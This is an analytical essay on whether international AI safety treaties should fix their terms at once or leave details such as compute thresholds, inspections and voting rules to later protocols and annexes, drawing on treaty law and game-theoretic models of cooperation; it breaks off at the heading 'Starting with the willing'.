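# Does deferring institutional detail help or hollow out international AI safety agreements?

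## What does it mean to agree first and settle the details later?

A framework agreement is a treaty in which states agree on common aims, some principles and a procedure for further talks, but leave most of their specific duties for later. States have used this form to address acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, climate change and tobacco. Some scholars now propose it for artificial intelligence (AI), including Villalobos and Maas (2024) in *Beyond a piecemeal approach*. Governments that cannot yet agree on which AI systems are dangerous, or on who may inspect them, might still agree on a framework. The dispute is over whether such an agreement leads to a regime (a treaty together with the bodies and rules that develop around it) that becomes stricter over time, or merely substitutes for one.

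International law has no definition of a framework agreement and no fixed model for one. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, describes a division of labour. The framework holds the objectives, the broad commitments and the general system of governance, while parallel or later agreements hold the detailed rules and the specific targets. Daniel Bodansky, an international lawyer, gave a similar account at a 1998 meeting on tobacco control, which WHO (1999), the World Health Organization, summarised. On that account a framework usually contains:

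- a statement of objectives and guiding principles;
- basic obligations, such as taking national measures, exchanging information and reporting;
- institutions, at least a regular conference and a secretariat;
- ways to review implementation and resolve disputes;
- a procedure for making more specific law.

Smith (2020), in *A Framework Convention for the Protection of the Environment*, calls this a skeleton on which states build at later conferences.

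The details can follow very soon. The experts at the tobacco meeting wanted states to adopt one or more detailed agreements together with the framework. Matz-Lück warns that frameworks and the agreements under them fall under the same law as all other treaties, so they are not automatically easier to negotiate or more flexible.

### From signature to a binding duty

A treaty goes through several steps before it obliges anyone to do much. Negotiators first adopt the text, by consensus or by a vote, which settles its wording. If a conference has no agreed voting rule, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting.

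Governments then sign, but signing most modern treaties with many members does not yet bind a state to their duties. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a drafting handbook, explains that signing signals an intention to join and obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The state accepts the treaty's duties later, by ratifying it. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. That time matters a good deal for AI, because the treaty binds states while private companies do most of the training.

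Even then, the treaty does not apply until it enters into force. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications first. Others require acceptance by states that account for a set share of a relevant activity. The founding terms of the International Copper Study Group (1989), for example, required acceptance by states with at least 80 percent of the world's copper trade. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold for computing capacity. This would keep it from starting without the states that have the most capacity, but it would also give those states a veto over its start.

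States can regain a veto after a treaty enters into force. Under a consensus rule, any state can block an outcome by formally objecting. Some treaties soften this rule. Parties to the 2000 UN protocol on human trafficking must try to reach consensus on an amendment, but if that fails they may adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is much stricter. An amendment needs a majority in favour and no votes against.

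### What the second stage can produce

The second stage is all the later bargaining to settle what the parties deferred in the first agreement. Much of it takes place in the conference of the parties, the regular assembly of the states that have joined. The tobacco convention's conference meets every two years, according to Bettcher in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, and can adopt protocols, guidelines, annexes and amendments. These instruments differ mainly in whom they bind and how much new consent they need.

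A protocol is a separate treaty under the framework. It adds specific duties, needs its own ratifications and binds only the states that join it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, adopted under the 1985 ozone convention. An amendment changes the existing text, but it too usually binds only the states that accept it, so members of the same treaty can end up under two different sets of rules.

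An annex holds technical detail, and drafters often make it quicker to change than the main text. Under the test-ban treaty, for example, a party can propose an administrative or technical change, the treaty body's director-general evaluates it, and an executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If the council favours the change and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect for every party 180 days after notification. The process takes about a year and requires no new ratifications. If even one party objects, the question goes to the full conference.

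Decisions of the conference are the lightest instrument. According to *From Negotiation to Implementation*, decisions under the treaties on hazardous waste and chemicals clarify existing provisions or support their use, while amendments, protocols and annexes develop the treaties further. The division is less clear in practice. Bodansky and Diringer (2010) recount in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* how the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species set up a standing committee in 1979. The committee gradually assumed the power to recommend trade suspensions against persistent violators, although the treaty's text contains no specific basis for this sanction.

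### Deferral, ambiguity and delegation

People describe all sorts of treaty provisions as "leaving things open", and the phrase hides differences that matter later on.

Deferral means that the parties openly leave a matter for later and name the body or process that will decide it. For example, a clause stating that "the Conference of the Parties shall adopt a list of prohibited uses at its second session" defers the list and assigns it to the Conference.

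Ambiguity is wording that the parties can read in different ways, whether or not anyone plans to settle the meaning. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands requires states to promote the "wise use" of wetlands on their territory, and Bodansky and Diringer point out that nobody can tell from the words alone what a wise use is. The parties defined the term in later decisions, but a government could have signed sincerely believing that it already used its wetlands wisely.

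States can delegate the decision to an expert body or office, which can then act without asking every state again. The clearest AI examples come from domestic law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act tasks the EU AI Office with revising its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models, and that a 2023 US executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar task.

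Deferral, delegation and ambiguity differ in whose agreement is still needed to fill the gap. States must bargain again over a deferred threshold, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block it. Experts can set a delegated threshold without going back to the states. An ambiguous threshold needs no further agreement, since each state can follow its own reading. Actual clauses mix these approaches. For example, states might postpone a number, ask a scientific panel to propose it and keep the final vote for themselves. That would be deferral with expert advice, because the panel cannot decide anything.

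Whether an agreement is ambiguous is also separate from whether it is legally binding. Ramsar is a binding treaty with a very vague standard. Bodansky and Diringer compare it with the World Bank's guidelines on foreign investment, which are not binding but contain detailed rules for calculating compensation after an expropriation.

### What an AI safety agreement could leave open

Almost any part of an AI agreement could wait, at least on paper.

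| Matter | What the first agreement might leave unsettled |
|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a training run, and whether later fine-tuning is part of it |
| Risk or compute thresholds | The level at which duties begin, and who may change it |
| Verification | Whether inspectors may enter data centres or states only report on themselves |
| Institutions | The mandate and membership of a promised secretariat, panel or inspectorate |
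| Voting rules | Which decisions need consensus and which a majority |
| Funding | Who pays, and whether poorer states receive help |
| Penalties | What follows a breach, and who decides that one has occurred |

Several of these rows usually come up together in the modalities phase, the part of the second stage that fixes a promised body's mandate, membership, funding and decision rules. Voting rules are a special case because they determine how the parties will close the other gaps. A conference without agreed voting rules may have to settle them before it can settle anything else.

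The threshold row, which the example below relies on, is measured in compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is easier to monitor than most other properties of a model because it depends on physical hardware from a concentrated supply chain. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By Scholefield and colleagues' count, published treaty proposals range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold spread. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to add later refinement and the computation a model uses in operation. The number and the definition are therefore hard to defer separately, because a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is looser if it leaves out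 half the computation.

### One clause in three versions

Suppose states want a clause on dangerous training runs. An invented vague version might read:

> Each Party shall take appropriate measures, in light of its capacity and circumstances, to ensure that developers on its territory train potentially dangerous AI models safely.

A second version is specific, with the threshold left to an annex:

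> Each Party shall designate a national authority and shall prohibit any training run on its territory that uses more computation than the amount in Annex A, unless the authority has first approved a safety assessment. The Conference of the Parties shall adopt Annex A at its first session.

The complete version supplies the number and the means of enforcing it:

> Each Party shall designate a national authority and shall prohibit any training run on its territory that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, counting all stages of training, unless the authority has first approved a safety assessment that includes the tests in Annex B. Inspectors from the Secretariat may enter any data centre on 48 hours' notice. A Party that permits an unapproved run shall lose its vote until the run stops.

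Suppose Annex B already lists the tests, and other articles create and fund the secretariat. Now suppose the treaty enters into force on a Monday, and on Tuesday a company plans to start a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without any safety assessment.

Under the vague version, the government must have some measure it can call appropriate. A voluntary code or an old product-safety law might be enough. The government can still let the run go ahead. A neighbouring state may complain that this is reckless, but it will struggle to say which rule the government has broken. The government would probably be in breach if it did nothing at all, but very little else would count as a breach.

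The second version requires the government to do one thing that outsiders can check, which is to designate its authority, but it does not require the government to stop the run. Annex A is still blank, so the prohibition applies to no run until the conference adopts a number. Drafters could fix this by adding one sentence: "Until the Conference adopts Annex A, the amount shall be 10<sup>25</sup> operations." This is a default rule, which applies if the second stage produces nothing by its deadline. Drafters can also make it apply from the first day, as this one does. The government would then have to block the run on Tuesday, and the states that dislike the number would be the ones with a reason to hurry the talks.

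The complete version requires the government to block the run until its authority has approved an assessment, and to let inspectors in. No government could do this without having the law, staff and technical expertise in place before entry into force. The complete version therefore moves much of the work to the period before ratification, and some states would probably never ratify.

The complete clause also becomes less effective over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the dangerous runs. To lower a threshold in the main text, the parties need an amendment, which usually binds only those who accept it. To lower one in an annex, under a procedure like the test-ban treaty's, they need about a year and no objections. The complete clause is much the strongest of the three at first,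 but after five years a version with a default rule and a working annex could well be stronger.

### What "stronger" means

That comparison uses the word "stronger" in more than one sense. The most demanding sense is depth, which is how far an agreement makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. Bodansky and Diringer use the word for features of a regime's design: how much authority its institutions have, whether it is legally binding, how strict and precise its duties are, and how well it checks compliance. Those features are easier to observe than depth and often go with changed behaviour, but they can mislead. For example, a precise and well-policed ban on runs of 10<sup>30</sup> operations is shallow if no developer plans one, because it doesn't change what anyone does.

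Participation covers which states join and how much of the regulated activity they account for. A hundred states without large data centres may add less to an AI agreement than one state that has many. Speed is how soon the duties apply and how quickly the parties can revise them. Durability is whether the agreement continues to influence what states do as governments, interests and technology change. Regimes can weaken after they are agreed. Bodansky and Diringer cite the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, which limited the majority voting that European states had agreed to in the Treaty of Rome.

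There is often a trade-off between participation and depth. Bodansky told the tobacco meeting that states tend to join framework agreements because joining does not entail significant substantive commitments. Such agreements stay shallow until protocols add those commitments, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. A regime could therefore look strong because 150 states had signed its framework agreement, even if only a dozen had joined the protocol that contains its duties.

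Laurens, writing on environmental treaties, observes that governments value stability for the legal certainty it gives them, but that updates requiring consensus among parties with diverse interests come slowly or not at all. Yet a treaty can last because its parties keep changing it. The parties to the 1974 convention on safety at sea, for example, have amended it 58 times, according to *Treaty amendment procedures* (2023).

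Even a regime that becomes deep and durable can take decades to do so. European states adopted their human rights convention in 1950. The court it provided for took eight years to set up, two more to decide its first case and another eight to find its first violation. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, and Bodansky and Diringer described it as in essence Europe's supreme court for individual human rights. They thought it had grown slowly mainly because states came to trust it only as they watched it work. They also conceded that a gradual process for climate change is not guaranteed to cut emissions in time. The timetable for AI may be even tighter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argue that regulators should revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

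## What can negotiators gain by leaving details open?

The most intuitive reason to leave details open is that states will know more later. Scholars of international cooperation also argue that deferral may shorten the bargaining and let hesitant governments join before they are ready to accept everything. In one well-known economic model, a gap in the contract holds a larger coalition together.

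### Waiting to learn

Governments may agree that a treaty would benefit them jointly without knowing which of them would gain most. Koremenos (2001) built a formal model of this situation in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. If the terms are permanent, a state that turns out to be losing must either accept them or break them, and a cautious government that foresees this may not sign. A limited term with a planned renegotiation reduces this risk, because the parties can try the agreement, find out who gains, and then adjust how the benefits are divided. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more valuable this arrangement is to them.

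The main case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

Koremenos also finds that renegotiation is worth less when outcomes depend heavily on things other than the agreement, because the parties then struggle to learn how it is working. An AI treaty would probably have this problem. If three years passed without a disaster, the cause might be the treaty, better safety methods at the companies, or luck. The treaty's burdens would be easier to see, since every government would know which of its companies had to postpone a training run.

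These arguments support provisional terms much more strongly than blank ones. The non-proliferation treaty prohibited its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons from the start, so members had 25 years of experience to judge. States learn how an agreement divides its gains by living under it, and they can't learn this from an annex that leaves its number blank. Some knowledge, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities, arrives without any treaty. Waiting for it can make sense, but it is a reason to include a procedure for revising the number, and only sometimes a reason to leave the number out.

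The economist Bård Harstad takes a similar view of climate agreements in *On International Cooperation* (2024). Nobody knows what emission limits the world will need in 500 years, so it would be unwise to fix them now. But Harstad argues that letting commitments expire is not the best way to update them. The old commitments can stay in force as the default while the parties negotiate new ones. In his model, states start with limits that are stricter than they expect to want, and later relax them by agreement. An observer could easily mistake this repeated relaxing for weakness. A state that has invested in clean technology can tolerate the strict default, which strengthens its bargaining position, so every state has a reason to invest beforehand. If the default is no rule at all, the stronger bargaining position goes to whichever state prefers having no rule.

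### Shorter haggling

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, the two governments would still have to choose among many forms of restraint, most of which would suit one of them better than the other.

Political scientists had long held that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of later retaliation deters cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and that caring about the future makes agreement harder. If the terms will last for decades, it is worth holding out for better ones.

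The model has two states and two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. They wait, at a cost, until one gives in. In the equilibria where neither gives in at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the gap between the two deals, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are what each loses per year without a deal. In Fearon's example, winning is 20 percent better than giving in and the states discount the future by 10 percent a year, so they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. If they discount by only 2 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to about 18 percent.

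Deferral can speed up agreement by making the first round less important, but only if negotiators postpone matters that are contested out of proportion to their value. If the framework settles only a quarter of what the states disagree about but still delivers the same benefits, the average wait in the patient case drops from five years to about 14 months. If it also delivers only a quarter of the benefits, the states lose only a quarter as much by waiting, and the average wait is five years again. Deferral would help with the choice of where to put a secretariat, for example. Inspections are both contested and valuable, so postponing them is much less certain to speed up agreement.

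Postponing a dispute also leaves states with the same reasons to hold out when they later negotiate a protocol that will bind them for decades. But Fearon suggests that a standing regime might make agreement easier by accumulating precedents, setting rules on who proposes what and when, and raising the political cost of failure. The Kennedy Round of trade talks illustrates the last of these. Its key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the US negotiators' legal authority ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, governments let the equivalent deadline pass three times. A deadline in a framework agreement is likely to work only if someone really loses by missing it.

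Fearon's model predicts that states will not bargain seriously if they expect that they could not enforce any deal. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, or sign something vague for political purposes, and Fearon counts some framework agreements in this group. States may therefore sign a framework quickly because deferring detail has solved the bargaining problem, or because nobody expects the terms to matter.

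US–Soviet arms control included both unserious and serious bargaining. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections, and the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, used the talks mostly to win over public opinion. By 1963 the two sides had spent six years negotiating a complete nuclear test ban and were stuck on how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. They agreed to a narrower ban that covered tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside, rather than sign a complete ban that left inspections undecided. Later in the decade, satellites made serious bargaining over missiles possible. Negotiators can thus narrow the subject of an agreement instead of leaving out the details. *Beyond a piecemeal approach* recommends a compromise for AI, a broad framework that already contains specific duties and means of implementation on the issues where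 states converge.

Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. Fearon acknowledges that when many compromises are possible, bargaining theory does not clearly show whether patience causes delay.

### Joining in steps

States rarely go straight from no cooperation to extensive cooperation. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, describe three gradual routes. States can begin with modest content and deepen it, begin with a few members and add more, or begin with a declaration and make it legally binding later. They take these routes because they are unsure about the problem, their partners' intentions and abilities, or political reactions at home and abroad. Each route lets a government commit only to what it finds acceptable for now and gives it a chance to resolve its doubts before going further. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft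 Law in International Governance*, also observed that states often prefer agreements that are less precise, impose weaker obligations or delegate less to outside bodies.

Whether wider participation is worth a shallower agreement depends on how much each additional member contributes. A standard model from environmental economics helps show why.

Suppose identical countries form a coalition of m members, and each member takes the interests of all the others into account. In convenient units, each member then cuts its emissions by m − 1, at a cost of (m − 1)²/2. A member that leaves saves this cost, but the other m − 1 members each cut one unit less, so it loses benefits worth m − 1. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 2, so nobody gains by leaving. With four, the saving is 4.5 and the loss is only 3, so a member would leave. The coalition therefore cannot grow beyond three,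 however much the countries care about the climate.

Harstad represents ambition with a weight w, between 0 and 1, that each member gives to the others' interests. Each member cuts w × (m − 1) units, where m is the number of members, and the largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/w members. At full weight, three members cut 2 units each, for a total of 6. At a weight of 0.1, the coalition can have 21 members, who also cut 2 units each, for a total of 42. The lower weight doesn't reduce each member's cut in the largest stable coalition, because members cut more as others join. Harstad uses the model to explain why governments moved from the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for 37 countries, to the Paris Agreement, which has 195 signatories and lets each country determine its own pledge.

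The result reverses when there are few countries. If there are only five, a weight of 0.1 produces five members who cut 0.4 units each, and their total of 2 is worse than what the ambitious coalition of three achieves. The best weight is then 0.5, at which all five join and cut 2 units each. Frontier AI looks more like the world of five countries than the world of 21, since a few states have most of the computing capacity. Real states are not identical, and a treaty that one of the important ones refuses to join might be worth very little. Still, once those states have joined, keeping an AI agreement shallow brings little further benefit.

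Weak agreements may also be steps towards a strong one. Karp and Sakamoto (2018) modelled countries that cannot make long-term commitments and cannot punish or reward one another. Patient countries can reach an effective agreement after a series of ineffective ones if they have what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism", an understanding that cooperation is possible but hard to achieve. The ineffective agreements in this model are short-lived, so countries keep renegotiating. The model therefore does not describe a framework that governments are content to keep for 30 years. Patience may also be of little use if the danger arrives before an effective agreement does.

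### Leaving investment out of the contract

The most surprising argument comes from Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*. In their model, a treaty that leaves out something important can attract many more members than a complete one. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every country decides whether to join the coalition.
2. The members choose how long the agreement will last and set an emission limit for each member in each period.
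3. All countries emit, with the members keeping to their limits.
4. All countries invest in green technology, which becomes available in the next period.

When the agreement expires, the countries start again from the first step.

If the members can also write their investments into the treaty, the old result returns and at most three countries join. If they can't, they face a hold-up problem. A country with plenty of green technology can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others will ask it to cut more. Each country foresees this, so it invests too little whenever a new negotiation is close. In the last period before the agreement expires, each member of a ten-country coalition invests only a tenth of what would be best for the coalition. A long agreement avoids the problem by putting off the next negotiation.

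This weakness can deter a country from staying out. Suppose ten countries are supposed to join and one does not. The other nine can sign a long agreement without it, or they can sign for a single period and wait for it to come back. Everyone will underinvest in green technology under the short agreement, but if the missing member is valuable enough, the nine still prefer to wait, so their threat to sign a short agreement is credible. The absent country would also lose, because it benefits from the others' green technology and they would build much less of it. It therefore does better to join at the start. The coalition then signs a long agreement and avoids the underinvestment that would have followed if a member had stayed out.

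The size of the coalition depends mainly on how costly technology is compared with simply using less energy. Harstad's lecture notes on the model, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give formulas for the limits. If countries value the next period at 90 percent of the present one and the two kinds of effort are equally costly, up to 21 countries can join. If technology is twice as costly, the maximum is four, because losing the others' investments is then a much smaller punishment for staying out. The maximum also falls if technology is very cheap, because the remaining members then find a short agreement too damaging and sign a long one without the absentee. Coalitions of two or three are always possible too, so the gap makes a large coalition feasible but does not guarantee one.

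A gap in the contract is neither always sufficient nor always necessary for a large coalition. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) added to the model a second clean technology that countries can build quickly. If it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters, and large coalitions become impossible again. Kovac and Schmidt, whose work Harstad reviews, found that large coalitions can form without any hold-up problem if the remaining members cannot sign one-period agreements.

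In the model, members fix their emission limits for every period and keep to them, and the treaty leaves out only their investments. In an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent would be a treaty that sets firm limits on dangerous training runs and lets each state decide how much to spend on safety research or monitoring equipment. The model doesn't support leaving the limits themselves blank. If the treaty covers neither emissions nor investments, countries act as they would have without it. Nor does the model support leaving out an inspectorate, because it assumes the compliance that inspectors are needed to check.

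The members must also be free to choose the agreement's length after they know who has joined. If the length is fixed, the maximum number of members returns to three. A framework that prescribes a new round of talks every few years, whoever has joined, removes the choice that made the threat work. It also makes frequent renegotiation routine, and frequent renegotiation is the punishment in the model. A state might hold back on developing tests for dangerous models because it expects the next conference to demand more of states that have excellent ones. Battaglini and Harstad's result is a good argument against specifying everything, but at least as good an argument for long, firm commitments on the central duty.

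### When is a framework the better bet?

A simple calculation brings the choice into focus. Suppose a complete treaty would be worth 100 and has a 20 percent chance of success. Its expected value is 20. A framework would be worth only 10 but has a 70 percent chance, and if states sign it, a later protocol adds 80 with probability q. The numbers are invented. The expected value of the framework is

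0.7 × (10 + 80q) = 7 + 56q

This exceeds 20 when q is more than 13/56, or about 0.23. At that threshold, the framework route leads to a protocol about 16 percent of the time, slightly less often than the direct route leads to a complete treaty, but the framework's own modest value makes up the difference.

So a framework can be the better bet even if its protocol will probably fail. But the threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change, here one at a time:

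| Change to the example | The framework wins if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| The complete treaty comes 5 years later, with benefits discounted at 5 percent a year | 0.15 |
| The protocol comes 10 years later, with the same discounting | 0.38 |
| States that sign nothing keep a 20 percent chance of a complete treaty later, and those that sign the framework lose it | 0.41 |
| The protocol attracts too few states and adds only 40 | 0.46 |
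| The protocol comes 4 years later, and its value halves every 2 years | 0.93 |

Delay can hurt either route. Fearon's model gives reasons to expect a long wait for a complete treaty, which favours the framework. But for a fast-moving danger, a late protocol matters more, because most of the framework's expected value comes from the protocol. If the protocol's value halves every two years, a six-year delay is enough to make the framework the worse choice, even if the protocol is certain to follow.

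The probability q also depends on the framework. Regular conferences may raise it by building trust and producing the knowledge that the protocol needs. But signing the framework may lower it by relieving the public pressure that led governments to negotiate, or by taking away the leverage of the more ambitious states. The record of protocol adoption under earlier treaties can give a rough idea of q, but not of what the same states would have agreed to without a framework.

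Finally, the calculation assumes that states get only one attempt. If they could try for the complete treaty, fail, and then sign the framework with its chances intact, they should always try the complete treaty first. Even if the protocol were certain, this order would be worth 70.4, against 63 for starting with the framework. Starting with the framework is therefore better only if a failed attempt at the complete treaty would reduce the framework's chances enough. With q at 0.5, they would have to fall from 70 percent to below 37.5 percent. That could happen if the talks ended in recrimination or used up the few years in which the leading states were willing to negotiate.

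## Why might the second stage fail to deliver?

Signing a framework may make a later protocol less likely. Most arguments for this concern what governments do between signing and the next round of talks, and the rest concern who has a veto when that round begins.

### Less pressure and fewer things to trade

Governments often start negotiating because voters, scientists or campaigners want action on a danger. Signing a treaty can satisfy many of these people, even if it requires very little. The remaining details, such as how to count computation, interest few people other than the companies and officials they affect.

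The closest experimental evidence concerns companies rather than treaties. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether firms can head off strict environmental laws by adopting modest voluntary programmes. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the modest programmes reduced demand for tougher regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If people react to treaties in the same way, a weak framework that nearly every state has signed will reduce demand for a stronger agreement more than one that prominent states have not signed.

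Pressure on governments may well not fade after they agree a framework. The framework creates regular conferences, where journalists and campaigners can ask what governments have done since the last one. If the pressure does fade, an accident could revive it at any time.

Signing the framework can also use up concessions that a state needs later to bargain for the deferred terms. Suppose inspections would leave state A 3 units worse off and state B 5 better off, while access to B's advanced chips would leave B 2 worse off and A 4 better off. If they trade the two together, A gains 1 and B gains 3. But if the framework grants the chips and defers the inspections, A will already have the chips when the inspections are negotiated, and accepting inspections would only leave it 3 worse off. B must then offer something new or threaten to cut off the chips, and the threat works only if the framework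 lets B do so.

Financial and technical help is an important concession of this kind. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared 211 global environmental treaties and protocols in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Agreements that offered assistance to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as those that did not, after controlling for age, subject and other design features. A framework that gives this help in return for general promises uses a strong inducement early. The ozone negotiators held it back until they set specific reduction targets. The 1985 convention contained neither targets nor assistance, and the Montreal Protocol and its amendments introduced both.

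### Positioning for the next round

States that expect further talks have a reason to prepare for them, and their preparations can do harm. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, modelled two regions that first choose their own climate policies and negotiate a binding agreement only later. Each region's fallback is what it would get if the talks collapsed. If a region has a share α of the bargaining power, the negotiation gives it

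own fallback + α × (joint value of the agreement − own fallback − other region's fallback)

A region can therefore improve its result by raising its own fallback or by lowering the other's. Lax pollution standards can do both. They save the region money now, and they make later cuts more expensive, so everyone expects it to pollute heavily if there is no deal. The more bargaining power a region has, the more its gain comes from damaging the other's fallback rather than improving its own.

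An example with invented numbers illustrates where this leads. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to two equally powerful regions together, and each would get 30 without it. They split the gain equally, so each gets 50. If one region builds many coal plants before the talks, its fallback rises to 34, its neighbour's falls to 18 and the agreement is worth only 96. The builder now gets 56 and the neighbour 40. If both build, both fallbacks fall to 22, the agreement is worth 92 and each region gets 46. Each region does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built.

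In the model, postponing the negotiation always leads to higher emissions after the agreement than negotiating at the start. Emissions can also be higher than if the regions had never negotiated. The equivalent for AI would be a government that expects talks on compute limits in three years and hurries to build data centres first. Governments already have strong commercial and military reasons to build them, though, so the prospect of talks might add little.

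Approaching talks can also discourage useful investment, through the hold-up problem. A University of Oslo article gives Harstad's example from climate negotiations within the European Union. Poland, which had little renewable energy, argued that Denmark could cut its emissions more easily because it had invested heavily in wind power. Harstad shows that a short-term agreement can leave countries worse off than no agreement if investment matters enough and the next talks are close.

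These results compare delay with an immediate binding agreement, or a short deal with a longer one, but often states can get neither the immediate agreement nor the longer deal. Beccherle and Tirole advise states in that situation to limit the actions they would use to improve their positions. If countries can't yet agree on an ambitious climate treaty, they should at least restrict how many future pollution permits they issue in advance and how many unused permits firms can save. An AI framework could similarly include a default cap on the largest training runs, but the cap would need to apply from signature, or states would rush to train their models before it started.

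### Control over whatever the treaty leaves out

In *Contracting States*, Cooley and Spruyt (2009) apply an idea from the economics of firms to agreements between states. An incomplete contract leaves some terms for later, so somebody must decide what happens in situations it does not cover. Economists call the power to make those decisions the residual rights of control. Cooley and Spruyt argue that whoever holds these rights has the advantage when the parties renegotiate.

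Military bases, which Spruyt (2009) discusses in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, are a good illustration. The United States is much more powerful than most of the countries that host its bases, but the hosts control the land and have repeatedly used this to bargain hard. Their position is stronger if another partner is available. Before Uzbekistan expelled US forces from their base in July 2005, Russia had signalled that it would accept a security relationship that intruded less on Uzbekistan's internal affairs.

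Data centres resemble bases in this respect. If a framework promises inspections "under procedures to be agreed", the host state decides who enters until states agree on those procedures. It can demand concessions in return for its consent, or simply wait while its companies continue training. A complete treaty would also need the host's consent, but the host could not get the treaty's other benefits without accepting the inspections.

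Weaker states can foresee this problem and refuse an open-ended deal. Spruyt explains the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way. The US economy made up almost 85 percent of the region's output, and Canada and Mexico could not have formed a coalition to offset it, so they preferred to exchange specific concessions at the start and leave little for later. The six states that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 were more evenly matched. France's economy was still larger than West Germany's in 1955, and under the planned voting system the three largest members could not outvote the three smallest. These states accepted a short treaty with many gaps and gave common institutions much of the power to fill them. The European Court of Justice used this power in 1963 and 1964 to rule that Community law applied directly inside member states and overrode national law, although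 governments had never clearly said so.

The European treaty deepened for decades, while NAFTA barely developed beyond its original terms. Cooley and Spruyt's theory therefore predicts trouble only when the states that would lose from filling a gap also control what happens until it is filled. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving an independent body the power to set inspection procedures, but the states with the data centres would have to agree to give up their advantage. Because computing capacity is so concentrated, AI is closer to the North American case than to the European one.

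### When everyone must agree

A framework can attract nearly every state by requiring very little. If it has a consensus rule, each of those states can then veto stronger requirements. The treaty develops only as fast as its least willing member allows, and that member may simply be content with the present level of effort without opposing the treaty's aims.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the Mediterranean Plan as an example in a 1996 passage that Bernauer and colleagues quote. The plan's members reached consensus on pollution by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping. They provided no way to enforce the minimal targets that were left, and pollution increased afterwards.

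The search for consensus may not have caused the failure. These governments may never have wanted to restrict dumping, in which case a stricter draft would have produced no treaty at all. Vague wording can result from weak commitment as well as cause it. Suppose ten groups of keen states write specific treaties, eight of which succeed, and ten groups of reluctant states sign frameworks, two of which lead to a protocol. Specific treaties would appear to succeed four times as often, even if the choice of form had made no difference.

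This objection applies to any comparison of treaties whose form the states chose themselves. A weak framework may have been the only one available, so its weakness is not evidence that deferral caused the harm. A change after signature would be better evidence, such as a state withdrawing a concession it had been ready to make, or building up capacity just before the talks meant to limit it. Malhotra and colleagues used experiments to isolate cause and effect, but researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to states.

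Negotiators may also overestimate how many members they gain by deferring detail. Bernauer and colleagues found that agreements with specific numerical targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications than similar agreements without them, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Taken at face value, this means that postponing numerical targets may attract members, but postponing inspection provisions probably won't.

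This finding may not fully apply to AI, because environmental monitoring may be too weak to deter anyone. Bernauer and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Their sample also leaves out talks that collapsed before producing a treaty, and disputes over inspections may have caused some of those collapses.

States also have less reason to comply if an agreement leaves out monitoring, because violations are more likely to go unnoticed. In Harstad's simplest model of compliance, members stop cooperating for good once they detect a violation. Suppose they value the next period at 90 percent of the present one. If they detect every violation, they can sustain the emission cuts that are best for the group. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, they can still sustain about 95 percent of those cuts, but with a one-in-a-hundred chance, only about 17 percent. So even crude monitoring from the first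 day may improve compliance a lot, at least where a single violation is not catastrophic.

A treaty can also avoid being limited to what its least willing member will accept by letting members do different amounts. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off between breadth and depth arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. Under a framework, states that want to do more can do so through a protocol, unless the framework requires a consensus of all its members to adopt one.

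### Starting with the willing

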